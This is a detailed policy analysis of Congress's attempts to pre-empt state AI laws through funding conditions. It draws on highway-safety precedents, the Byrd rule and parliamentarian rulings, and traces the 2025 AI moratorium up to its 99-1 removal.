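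In 1978 Congress decided that a state could lose up to 10 percent of certain highway funds if too many of its drivers exceeded 55 mph on roads posted at that speed. The allowed share of speeding drivers was 70 percent in 1979, according to the Minnesota House Research Department, and later fell to 50 percent. In 1986 the transportation secretary moved to withhold a total of $7 million from Arizona and Vermont.

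States had to measure their own drivers' speeds, and some found it easier to change how they measured than to slow drivers down. Maryland is the clearest example in GAO's *Highway Safety* (1988), a review of six states. Its police wrote about 150,000 speeding tickets in 1984, but too many drivers still exceeded the limit, and the federal government withheld 10 percent of some of the state's highway money. Maryland then drew a new sample of roads, moving ten monitoring sites to account for hills and congestion, and returned to compliance.

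Maine also drew a new sample that left out its fastest sites. Federal officials threw out some results from Maine and Vermont after finding that police had parked patrol cars beside the monitors during measurement. One of New York's sites was in a residential neighborhood, and a tree hid its 55 mph sign. Vermont did get back into compliance by writing more tickets, with heavier penalties, and putting the governor in advertisements. But across the six states, GAO found no relationship between a state's compliance figures and its death rate on rural interstates.

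In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph, and 39 had done so by March 1988. It repealed the national limit in 1995, and many states raised their limits further. The 55 mph condition led every state to adopt the limit, but it gave Congress much less control over enforcement, and most states raised their limits soon after they were allowed to.

### *Nevada v. Skinner*

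Nevada had the strongest coercion argument of any state in these disputes because it stood to lose nearly all its federal highway money. In 1985 its legislature authorized a 70 mph limit that would end if federal officials threatened that money. At 7:30 a.m. on July 1, 1986, the state posted 70 mph on a 33-mile stretch of Interstate 80. About a minute later, a federal official notified the state that all its future highway funds would stop, and the higher limit expired.

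Nevada sued, arguing that a state threatened with the loss of 95 percent of its highway money had no real choice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument in *Nevada v. Skinner* (1989). Judge Stephen Reinhardt doubted that courts could measure coercion. He asked whether they should look at the share of the program's money at risk, the share of the state's income needed to replace that money, or the other funds available. Nevada had no income tax, and he wondered whether a state free to raise taxes could ever be coerced. The Supreme Court later answered some of these questions in the Medicaid case by comparing the threatened loss with the state's whole budget.

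Reinhardt did not need to settle those questions. He held that coercion was irrelevant because Congress could have imposed a national speed limit under its power over interstate commerce, and withholding money was a milder way to reach the same result.

That reasoning would help defenders of a condition on AI laws, since Congress can regulate AI companies under the commerce power. The decision also comes from the appeals court that covers California. But Reinhardt assumed that Congress could order a state to adopt a speed limit, and three years later the Supreme Court held in the radioactive-waste case that Congress cannot give state legislatures such orders. Congress could still set a federal speed limit for drivers. For AI, the argument now works only if Congress could validly ban enforcement of state AI laws directly, which is disputed.

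### The drinking age

The 1984 drinking-age statute put a smaller share of money at risk, 5 percent of certain highway funds in the first year and 10 percent in the second. About 20 states already had a drinking age of 21, according to dates collected in Miron and Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009). Another 23 had raised theirs by October 1986, when the penalty began. The last seven followed by July 1988. Wyoming was the last, and its lower age had drawn young drinkers across what people called a "bloody border", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Last Call* (2025).

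Some legislatures planned for a return to the lower drinking age. Colorado, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, South Dakota, Texas and West Virginia wrote their laws so that the higher age could be repealed if the courts struck down the federal statute. Texas and Kansas also wrote theirs to let the age drop back once the federal penalties expired. Expiry was a realistic prospect because Congress had originally provided for only two years of penalties and promised to return the money to any state that complied later.

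Congress closed that gap in April 1986, in a budget reconciliation act, by making the penalty apply every year. Under the U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age* (2024), a state that lowered its drinking age today would lose 8 percent of its main highway funds each year and could not recover them. Every state has kept the age at 21. Because the penalty has never ended, nobody knows how many states would keep that age without it.

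It is also uncertain whether the drinking age of 21 saved lives in the states that adopted it reluctantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, credited the law with saving 21,887 lives through 2002, and most earlier research linked a higher drinking age to fewer deaths. Miron and Tetelbaum instead found that any national reduction came from states that had acted before the federal government pressed them. If they are right, a law may do less when a state passes it for the money than when the state wants it.

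### The 0.08 limit

Congress tried a reward before a penalty when it wanted states to lower the blood-alcohol limit for drivers from the usual 0.10 percent to 0.08. In 1998 it offered $500 million in grants, spread over six years, to states with the lower limit. Sixteen states had already passed such laws. By October 2000 only Washington State, Texas and the District of Columbia had joined the states already enforcing such a law, according to *Operation of Motor Vehicles by Intoxicated Persons* (2003), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Federal Highway Administration. Washington State had passed its law before the grants existed.

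In October 2000 Congress added a penalty for states without a 0.08 law. They would lose 2 percent of certain highway funds in fiscal 2004, rising by two points a year to 8 percent in fiscal 2007. NHTSA's *0.08 BAC Sanction* (2001) explained that a state had four years to pass the law and get its withheld money back. Eighteen states had a qualifying law when the penalty passed. Two years later 33 had one, and by mid-2004 all 50 had passed one.

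Many states waited as long as they could. Stewart Iverson, the Iowa Senate's majority leader, told Governing that he opposed the lower limit "simply because Congress said you have to pass it". Iowa stood to lose nearly $5 million in 2004 and almost $19 million in 2007, at a time when states had large budget deficits. Delaware passed its law last, with about $3.3 million at risk, according to Insurance Journal's *First State Delaware Last on .08 Blood-Alcohol Drunken Driving Law* (2004).

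Many states refused to comply when Congress threatened only to redirect their highway money. In 2003, 13 states had no law against open alcohol containers in cars, and 18 had not passed the required license penalties for repeat drunk drivers. Those states accepted having to shift some construction money into safety programs, the same penalty Congress had used for helmet laws in the 1990s.

Congress put the 0.08 penalty in the annual transportation spending act for fiscal 2001. Provisions in such acts usually last a year, but this one applied in fiscal 2007 "and in each fiscal year thereafter" (U.S. Code, *Safety incentives to prevent operation of motor vehicles by intoxicated persons*, 2004). A spending bill can therefore carry a permanent funding condition if Congress writes it that way.

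### Does the record carry over to AI?

The highway cases support the premise of an AI funding condition, that money can get states to accept terms they dislike. The penalty for not adopting a 0.08 blood-alcohol limit led 32 states to adopt it in less than four years, although it never put more than 8 percent of the affected highway funds at risk. Congress has put these conditions in both a spending act and a reconciliation act, so either kind of bill can work in principle. However, the reconciliation act passed in 1986, when the Byrd rule was brand new, so it is weak evidence of what the Senate would allow now.

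The biggest difference between highway money and BEAD money is timing. Highway money comes every year, so a state that keeps violating a condition loses money again the next year. NTIA allocated BEAD money only once, in 2023. After a state has spent its share, the federal government has nothing left to withhold and must try to get money back.

A one-time broadband grant of $300 million would equal almost 16 years of Iowa's $19 million annual penalty, so it could put more pressure on a state on the day it decides whether to sign. Five years after the state had spent the money, the pressure might be close to zero. If the helmet case is a guide, many states would then go back to enforcing their AI laws. They could do so more easily than states repealed their helmet laws, because an attorney general who had only paused enforcement could resume it without the legislative vote that repeal required.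 Congress could reduce this problem by keeping the right to recover the grant for many years, or by requiring each state to pass its own moratorium.

Congress would also be offering states a reward, and the highway rewards worked poorly. The 1998 grants led to almost no new 0.08 laws, and the 1991 grants did little for helmets. The coercion rule still gives sponsors of an AI condition a reason to prefer new money. But the non-deployment funds total about $21 billion, some 42 times the 0.08 grants. States have also known their BEAD allocations since 2023, so losing the money might feel more like a penalty than a missed reward.

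Congress also mostly used highway conditions to ask states to add a safety rule, while an AI moratorium would ask them not to regulate. This difference matters little for the constitutional argument, since the Court in *Murphy* treated orders to act and orders not to act alike.

Most states had to pass a bill to satisfy each highway condition, but a state with no AI laws could accept a moratorium without changing anything. A long list of states accepting the money would therefore be weak evidence that the condition had worked. Stronger evidence would be states such as California and New York giving up the laws they already have. California has held out against a highway condition before. It never had a helmet law for adults while the original penalty was in force, and then required helmets for all riders in 1992, after a long public debate.

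States would find it harder to evade an AI moratorium unnoticed than they did the 55 mph speed limit. Federal officials had to measure traffic to learn whether a state was enforcing the limit. A state that enforces an AI law has to investigate or sue a company, and that company would have a strong reason to complain to the federal government.

Deciding which laws count would be much harder under an AI moratorium than it was under the blood-alcohol condition. That condition was based on a single number, and states and federal officials still disagreed about whether particular laws met it. Federal officials rejected Rhode Island's first 0.08 law because it imposed civil rather than criminal penalties. In Iowa, they approved a proposed bill and then quickly decided it was too lenient. Under a moratorium, an official might have to decide whether a state's rules on insurance-pricing software were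 AI laws, and the state's grant could depend on the answer.

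## What does the Byrd rule let a budget bill do?

The 1986 reconciliation act that made the drinking-age penalty permanent also wrote the Byrd rule into law. Committees had begun using reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, for measures that had little to do with the budget. The Byrd rule lets any senator try to get such measures removed. A sponsor who wants to block state AI laws with a bare majority therefore has to write a provision that can survive a Byrd rule challenge.

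### How a reconciliation bill passes

Congress starts with a budget resolution, a plan for federal spending and revenue that the House and Senate both adopt. The president does not sign it, and it is not a law. In the resolution, Congress can instruct particular committees to change the laws they oversee so that the budget changes by a stated amount. In 1990, for example, it told the Senate Commerce Committee to cut $232 million from its programs in fiscal 1991, according to Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does*. The committee could choose how to reach that figure. A committee that receives no instruction has no part in the budget bill.

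Each committee writes its own part of the bill, and the Budget Committee combines the parts without changing their substance, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) explained. Senate debate on the bill ends after 20 hours, so the minority cannot filibuster it. Amendments must be relevant to the bill, but senators may offer as many as they like. When the debate time runs out, they vote on the remaining amendments one after another, often through the night, in a process called a "vote-a-rama". The amendments and the bill normally need only a simple majority. The House must pass the same text before the bill goes to the president.

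The Senate can remove a provision by simple majority if the provision needs only a simple majority to pass. In late June 2025, opponents of the AI provision could remove it with the votes of every Democrat and four Republicans, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

### The six tests

Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, counted 122 items in the 1985 reconciliation bill that he thought did not belong there. The Senate adopted his rule unanimously. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) explains its six definitions of "extraneous" matter, which are now in 2 U.S.C. 644(b)(1). A provision is extraneous if:

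- (A) it does not change federal outlays (the money the Treasury actually pays out) or revenue;
- (B) it raises outlays or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has missed its budget target;
- (C) it lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee responsible for that part of the bill;
- (D) its effects on outlays or revenue are "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary components;
- (E) it would add to the deficit in years after the period the bill covers, and the rest of that committee's part does not make up the difference;
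- (F) it makes recommendations about Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

Many tax cuts in reconciliation bills expire because of Test E. Tests A and D matter most for a ban on state AI laws.

To enforce the rule, a senator must raise a point of order, a formal objection that can target anything from a whole section to a single word. The senator presiding over the chamber then rules on it. If the ruling goes against the provision, that text is removed and the rest of the bill goes forward. The provision's supporters can move to waive the rule before the ruling or appeal afterward, but either takes 60 votes, the threshold they were trying to avoid by using a budget bill. A waiver makes an exception for that provision, while a successful appeal changes how the Senate interprets the rule in future.

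The presiding officer relies on the parliamentarian, the Senate official who advises on the rules. Elizabeth MacDonough held that job during all the disputes described here. She settles most of them before the bill reaches the floor, in a process staff call the "Byrd bath". Aides from both parties send her written arguments, then argue in person, and she tells them which provisions she considers extraneous. Committees usually delete or rewrite those provisions.

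Legal scholar Jonathan Gould (2024) studied these decisions in *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine*, using newly released records and interviews with Senate staff. He found that most come with no more than a paragraph of explanation, which makes it hard to say exactly why a provision passed or failed.

MacDonough's advice does not bind the Senate. The presiding officer could ignore it, and a simple majority could then defeat any appeal. But Senator John Cornyn said in 2021 that neither party had ignored a parliamentarian's ruling since 1975. In 2025 Majority Leader John Thune said that overruling her would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster", the tactic that makes 60 votes necessary. So Republicans who wanted an AI provision in the bill had to persuade her.

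### How a condition can count as budgetary

Test A makes funding conditions possible because it counts budgetary changes that result from "changes in the terms and conditions under which outlays are made". A rule about who may receive a grant can therefore count as budgetary even though the rule itself spends nothing. Formulas for calculating benefits usually qualify too.

MacDonough's office has described a qualifying condition as one that is necessary or essential to deciding how the money is distributed. The Congressional Research Service suggests checking this by removing the condition and seeing whether the estimate of federal spending changes. If the estimate stays the same, the condition is arguably extraneous.

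Suppose Congress offers states $500 million if they pause their AI laws, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, expects states entitled to $100 million to refuse. CBO would then estimate the cost at $400 million, compared with $500 million without the condition, so the condition has a budget effect of $100 million. If CBO expected every state to accept, or expected the refused money to go to other states, removing the condition would not change the estimate. On this reading, an AI condition looks most budgetary when CBO expects some states to refuse it.

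In practice, the Senate has readily allowed budget bills to put conditions on grants and tax credits. The 1990 reconciliation act added eligibility conditions to federal grants for managing coastal land, to pursue policy goals that Congress stated openly. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 reserved the full value of certain energy tax credits for projects that paid workers the prevailing wage. Opponents argued that the wage condition's budget effect was merely incidental to a labor policy, but MacDonough rejected the challenge.

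Gould concludes that the rule "squarely" allows conditions on spending. He thinks this is sensible because the parliamentarian would otherwise have to decide whether the wage requirement was part of the energy subsidy or a separate labor law attached to it, and the text could support either description. Justice O'Connor, in her *Dole* dissent, wanted judges to make roughly that kind of distinction. A condition can therefore satisfy the Byrd rule and still be vulnerable in court.

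### The minimum-wage ruling

Test D is harder to apply because it compares a provision's budget effect with its policy effect, which are different kinds of things. A provision can fail despite a large budget effect if its policy effect is much larger, while a small budget effect can be enough if the provision changes little else.

In 2021 Democrats tried to use a pandemic relief bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. CBO had estimated that a nearly identical proposal would add $76.9 billion to federal deficits over ten years, directly affect 17 million workers, and leave 1.4 million more people unemployed by the last year of the phase-in. MacDonough advised that the provision broke the Byrd rule. Senator Bernie Sanders offered it again as a floor amendment that March, and the presiding officer sustained a point of order against it.

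According to Gould, neither ruling came with an explanation. Gould asked Senate staff what they thought had decided the outcome. Some pointed out that the budget effects were indirect. Employers would have paid the higher wages, and federal money would have changed hands only later, as workers paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits. Others stressed that the provision was an order to private businesses and would have affected them much more than the Treasury. Under either explanation, budget effects of $76.9 billion were not enough to satisfy the rule.

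MacDonough did give reasons later in 2021, when Democrats proposed a path to permanent residence for about 8 million immigrants. CBO expected the extra benefit payments to add $140 billion to deficits, but she called the proposal a "tremendous and enduring policy change that dwarfs its budgetary impact".

In 2015 MacDonough ruled differently on two provisions that did almost the same thing, because only one took the form of a budget change. Republicans wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most people have health insurance. MacDonough objected, although repealing it along with a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. She then allowed Republicans to reduce the penalty for having no insurance to zero, reasoning that a penalty is a source of revenue that Congress can adjust and that the requirement itself would remain. Senator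 Ron Wyden compared the result to "having speed limits but not fines for violating".

### Why the House's flat ban probably failed

The Byrd rule does not apply in the House, which passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025 as part of its reconciliation bill. The same section included $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with AI.

In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argued that the ban could not survive in the Senate. He accepted that state AI laws might remotely affect the federal budget, perhaps by changing what agencies pay for AI products. But he thought any such effect was plainly incidental to a ban whose purpose was to stop states from regulating. The minimum-wage and immigration proposals had much closer links to the budget, and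 both failed.

Weil also rejected the argument that the ban was a condition of the $500 million, writing that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary term of a grant for upgrading one department's computers.

Removing the ban from the bill leads to the same answer, because the Commerce Department would still have received and spent its $500 million. The money was going to a federal department, while the ban applied to states, which could not avoid it by refusing anything. Even Americans for Tax Reform's *senate commerce obbb draft would speed innovation*, which supported preemption, described the House version as unlikely to survive.

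Defenders of the ban can argue from the wording of test D, since in ordinary English an effect is "merely incidental" if it is a minor by-product. Gould thinks a provision whose impact was 60 percent policy and 40 percent budget should pass on the text, because 40 percent is not incidental, and he argues that the immigration ruling and others stretched the phrase beyond its plain meaning. A defender could also say that the Commerce Department would be buying commercial AI systems and that conflicting state rules could make them more expensive, so the ban protected the value of the money. Unlike the minimum-wage increase, the ban also gave no orders to private businesses.

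This case is weak even on Gould's looser reading. Someone would first have to show that the ban saved the government a meaningful sum, which would be hard because state AI laws were few and mostly new. The same reasoning would let Congress use reconciliation to override any state law that raised a federal supplier's costs, including wage and building rules. MacDonough's office also treats removing a regulation the same way as imposing one. If she had accepted the ban, a later Senate could have cited that decision to impose AI rules by simple majority. Weil's view is more convincing, although the Senate never had to test it.

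### Why the Senate's condition survived

On June 5, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version of the budget bill without the ban, as Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* reported. It offered states $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure on the condition that they pause enforcement of their AI laws. The law firm Covington wrote on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that the change anticipated a Byrd rule problem with the House ban.

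The condition passes test A fairly easily, since the new grants are outlays and the pause is a condition of receiving them. It also passes test C, because the Commerce Committee oversees the broadband program. Test D looks much harder to pass if it simply weighs the budgetary effect against the non-budgetary one. The $500 million was less than 1 percent of the budget effect of the minimum-wage increase, which still failed the test, and the pause could have affected AI laws in every state.

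A state could refuse a funding condition by turning down the money. Gould found that MacDonough's office is much friendlier to programs that people can choose to join than to mandates, and conditions on spending have usually passed. A reported ruling from 2017 fits this pattern. Republicans wanted to repeal federal health insurance regulations and argued that the repeal was budgetary because subsidies were tied to those rules. MacDonough noted that the regulations affected about 320 million people but the subsidies only about 10.5 million, according to Legislative Procedure, a site about congressional rules. A condition that binds only the states that take a grant avoids this mismatch.

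Cruz made a related argument to reporters, saying the provision was "drafted as budgetary language on the BEAD program" and was integral to making the spending effective, according to Axios. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied, "It's clearly policy. It's also nuts." The provision could be both budgetary language and policy, because the rule allows policy that takes the form of a spending condition.

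Opponents also questioned whether the first Senate text was really a condition on funding. Axios (2025) reported that an aide to Senator Edward Markey said the senator's office read the text as requiring states to stop regulating AI even if they did not want the money. If that reading was right, the text had the same flaw as the House ban.

### The rulings of June 2025

Senate Democrats announced on June 21 that MacDonough had cleared the provision. Marx (2025) noted in *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* that the provision needed only a simple majority to pass. Covington called the ruling a surprise.

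She did not publish her reasons. Two days later, Axios (2025) reported that the provision had survived because CBO now estimated a small budget effect for individual parts of it. People familiar with the talks said it also helped that the text set aside $25 million for purchasing agreements with suppliers of AI infrastructure. These changes strengthened the provision under test A by tying it to spending with an official cost. They cannot fully explain its survival, since the minimum-wage increase had a far bigger official cost and still failed. The main reason was probably the Senate's tolerance of spending conditions.

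After the announcement, senators still disagreed about which money the condition covered. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the text let the administration cancel existing BEAD grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause. On that reading, the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. On June 25 Cruz's committee said that only states that took some of the new $500 million would have to comply. His office added that the government had already committed all the older BEAD money to the states and that CBO had confirmed the condition applied only to the new funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text still held $42 billion "hostage".

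MacDonough met both senators that night. The next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough was asking Cruz to rewrite the provision, but was vague about the exact request. The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'* reported that MacDonough was concerned the text might break the rules. Cruz's office declined to discuss private consultations and publicly accused Democrats of wishful thinking.

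On Friday, June 27, Democrats announced the Senate parliamentarian's revised advice, which was that the provision would satisfy the Byrd rule only if its conditions reached no money beyond the new $500 million. Axios understood this to mean that the text had to say plainly that the conditions did not apply to the older BEAD money.

It is not obvious why the Byrd rule would require that. Congress regularly uses reconciliation to change the terms of existing programs, Medicaid above all, and Gould found that such changes usually pass Byrd rule review more easily than new programs do. The most likely explanation is that a condition on the older money would have reached states that did not want the new grants. The pause would then have been close to a nationwide mandate, supported by a budget estimate that covered only $500 million. MacDonough's office also dislikes using reconciliation to amend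 laws that Congress passed in the ordinary way, as it did the law that created BEAD.

Her advice greatly reduced the pressure the provision could put on states. Divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, $42.45 billion is about $758 million each, while $500 million is about $9 million. Actual shares vary widely, but California and New York would have had little reason to give up their AI laws for amounts that small. The smaller sums also made the narrower condition less open to a coercion claim.

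### Could companies have enforced the moratorium?

Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock (2025) thought Cruz's text still did not match the advice. They wrote their memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, for the Institute for Law & AI on June 26 and considered its points still relevant to the June 30 text. They thought a court would probably apply the moratorium to all $42.45 billion, but that an amendment could fix this.

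Cruz's office said that a state could lose older money only if it first took new money and then violated the condition attached to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Even on that account, the condition could affect older grants. Cantwell argued that the commerce secretary could also refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money.

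Arnold and Bullock's other objection was about who could enforce the moratorium. The text said that no covered state "may enforce" its AI laws, wording similar to that of the Airline Deregulation Act. Under that act, courts have let companies sue to stop states from enforcing preempted laws. An AI developer could have done the same, or cited the moratorium in its defense if a state sued it.

Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws was a valid term of a grant, but argued that letting private companies sue could not be a necessary term, because the companies were not parties to the grant and their lawsuits would come long after the state had received the money. They recommended making loss of the new BEAD money the only penalty.

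Their argument is strong because a right to sue does not determine how the government distributes the grants. A defender of the right could answer that it makes a state's promise more reliable, which Congress may care about when it decides what to pay for, but it is hard to see how this would change CBO's estimate. If Arnold and Bullock are right, the Byrd rule limits what reconciliation can offer AI companies. Congress could pay a state to stop enforcing its AI laws, but a company sued by a state that broke its promise would have to rely on the federal government to withhold the money.

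The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1 without a formal point of order that would have settled the issue, so MacDonough's advice is the only guidance on it. R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* notes that informal advice carries less weight than a ruling from the presiding officer or a vote of the Senate. Another sponsor could cite the June 2025 advice in support of a narrow condition on new money, but a future parliamentarian would be freer to depart from it.

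### The 2026 reconciliation bill

Senate Republicans turned to reconciliation again in spring 2026, this time to fund immigration enforcement. The draft contained about $39.2 billion from the Judiciary Committee and $32.5 billion from the Homeland Security Committee, Roll Call reported. Most of the money was for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection.

That bill was poorly suited to another attempt at the AI condition. Neither committee oversees the broadband program, so test C would have been an obstacle to reusing the 2025 text. A sponsor would have had to attach AI terms to grants that one of the two committees oversees, such as money for state police or homeland security. The parliamentarian's published advice on the Homeland Security part concerned immigration. Democrats said she had found that some provisions in that part would need 60 votes, according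 to the Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*.

Democrats could use the 2025 rulings just as well if they later won both chambers and the presidency. R Street warns that one party can use reconciliation to undo what the other has done with it. The kind of condition that pays states to pause their AI laws could also pay them to pass such laws.

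## How did the 2025 AI moratorium lose 99–1?

By late June 2025 the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the AI moratorium could stay in the budget bill as a funding condition. Its sponsors still had to persuade enough Republicans to keep it there. In the last days they offered to shorten it from ten years to five. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the Senate version, voted for removal.

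### The House ban

Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in early May by asking technology executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that he wasn't sure what that meant but liked the sound of one light federal approach (Brown and O'Brien, Associated Press, 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*).

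On May 11 Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text that included a ten-year ban. The ban covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. The committee's *Committee Print* (2025) defined such a system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. That definition would have covered the software that banks use to score borrowers and landlords use to screen tenants, including programs older than modern AI.

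The exemptions were badly drafted. They covered laws that help companies deploy AI, laws that streamline permits and similar procedures, laws that place no special requirements on AI, and laws that charge only reasonable fees. The committee joined the four items with "and", so read literally, a state law had to meet all four to survive, and few would have. An ordinary fraud statute arguably does not regulate AI and so never needed an exemption, but a state attorney general suing over a fraudulent chatbot would have had to win that argument in court.

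Tech Policy Press reported that an amendment to remove the ban failed in committee. Before the floor vote, House Republicans made two changes, which appear in the AI legislation database AGORA under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). They limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which excludes very little, and exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The exemption protected many state laws against sexual deepfakes. It also gave states an incentive to make violations of AI rules crimes instead of civil offenses, since that could have kept the rules in force.

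The House passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If one supporter had voted no, the bill would have failed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for it and later said she had not noticed the moratorium. She threatened to vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the moratorium still in it, MeriTalk reported.

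### Cruz's version

The funding condition Cruz released on June 5 required states to pause enforcement of their AI laws "temporarily", according to MLex's *Cruz releases reconciliation text with 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025), but the pause would have lasted ten years.

Democrats on Cruz's committee asked him to hold a markup, where the committee could debate and amend the bill. A letter published by Sen. Blunt Rochester's office complained that Cruz was "fast tracking" major policies through a partisan floor process. Reconciliation makes this easy because the Senate can take up a chairman's text without committee debate. Without a markup, the sponsors had no early test of how many Republicans disliked the provision.

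Cruz revised the text in late June while the parliamentarian was reviewing it. By then he had relabeled the moratorium a "temporary pause", Axios reported. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the $500 million program "optional" for states and said it would not affect participating states' "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property. Cantwell still argued that the text also endangered states' older BEAD grants.

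The provision's supporters cared much more about the pause than about the grants. Cruz's staff quoted eleven supporters in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, and only one, the Information Technology Industry Council, mentioned the $500 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised "a 10-year moratorium", the phrase Cruz had been trying to drop.

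### The arguments

Supporters mainly argued that differing state laws would raise companies' costs. A company usually sells the same AI product in every state, so fifty different sets of rules could force it to follow the strictest or maintain several versions. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply. Startup groups and the Chamber added that small firms would be hurt most because they can't afford large legal departments. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a related constitutional argument that Congress should regulate AI because it "doesn't understand state borders."

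States and localities had about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. That figure is weak evidence of a patchwork because legislatures reject most bills, and complying with fifty laws that have the same requirements costs little more than complying with one. States' rules for frontier developers later turned out to be similar. But nobody could know that in June 2025, when neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act had become law, so the moratorium's supporters could reasonably worry about rules that did not yet exist.

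Supporters' other main argument for the moratorium was that Chinese companies would catch up if state rules slowed American ones. Seventeen Republican governors agreed that competition with China mattered but replied that the country "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win it. Neither side estimated how much state laws would slow companies down.

Opponents pointed to harms that states were already trying to prevent. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to senators that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The governors cited an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose when someone is talking to an AI. Half the states had passed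 laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, most of them within the previous year.

Republican state lawmakers argued for state authority. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News. Dan Knodl of Wisconsin described states as laboratories that could do much of Congress's work for it.

Supporters and opponents disagreed most sharply over what would replace state law. Supporters said the moratorium would give Congress time to write a careful national standard. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it "a pragmatic compromise" that put getting regulation right ahead of getting it fast. But no version required Congress to write a standard, or ended the pause early if Congress failed to. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media,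 said the ban would have stopped states from protecting people while "offering nothing in return at the federal level".

Steyer's was the strongest objection to the House version. A moratorium might even have made a federal law less likely, because companies would have had less reason to keep asking Congress for a single rule once states could not enforce their own. Rinehart could answer that Congress legislates badly when states rush it. But Congress has still not passed a general AI law, so if the House ban had taken effect in July 2025, the country would by now have gone 17 months without a federal law or most state ones.

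### The letters

State officials, many of them Republicans, organized quickly against the moratorium. A bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress on May 16, five days after the committee released its text. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, counted 40 attorneys general opposed. Alan Wilson, South Carolina's Republican attorney general, said that Congress wanted to "tie our hands". After the House vote, more than 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states sent their own letter, StateScoop reported. They said a ban would make it harder for them to deal with deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

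Two more letters arrived as the Senate prepared to vote. On June 26, organizations representing states, cities and counties sent one, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. The next day, 17 Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They supported the rest of the bill, which they called "a win for the American people", but objected to Congress "burying" the end of state AI regulation in a budget bill "without a thoughtful public debate".

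The governors' letter probably mattered most. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary, so it was hard to dismiss her as a partisan opponent. The 17 governors' states had 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans. Any of those senators who voted for the moratorium would have been opposing a governor of their own party over their state's powers.

### The five-year compromise

The most important Republican critic in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act. On Sunday night, June 29, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz (Communications Daily, 2025).

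*Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the text from Sen. Blackburn's office, cut the pause from ten years to five. The five years would have started when the bill became law, no matter when a state took its money. NTIA could have awarded the money until September 2030, so a state that accepted a grant in 2029 would have committed to only about a year of the pause.

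The new exemption covered "generally applicable" laws and listed examples, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Cruz and Blackburn also corrected the House list by replacing one "and" with "or", so that a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify. They left out the House's exemption for criminal penalties, which would have protected a state law making it a crime to create sexual AI images of adults. Under the compromise, the state would have had to show that such a law fitted one of the listed categories.

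The table shows how the provision changed.

| Version | Length | Form | New money for states | Main state laws exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 11 | 10 years | Ban on enforcement | None | Laws that promote AI; some general laws, depending on how a court read the list |
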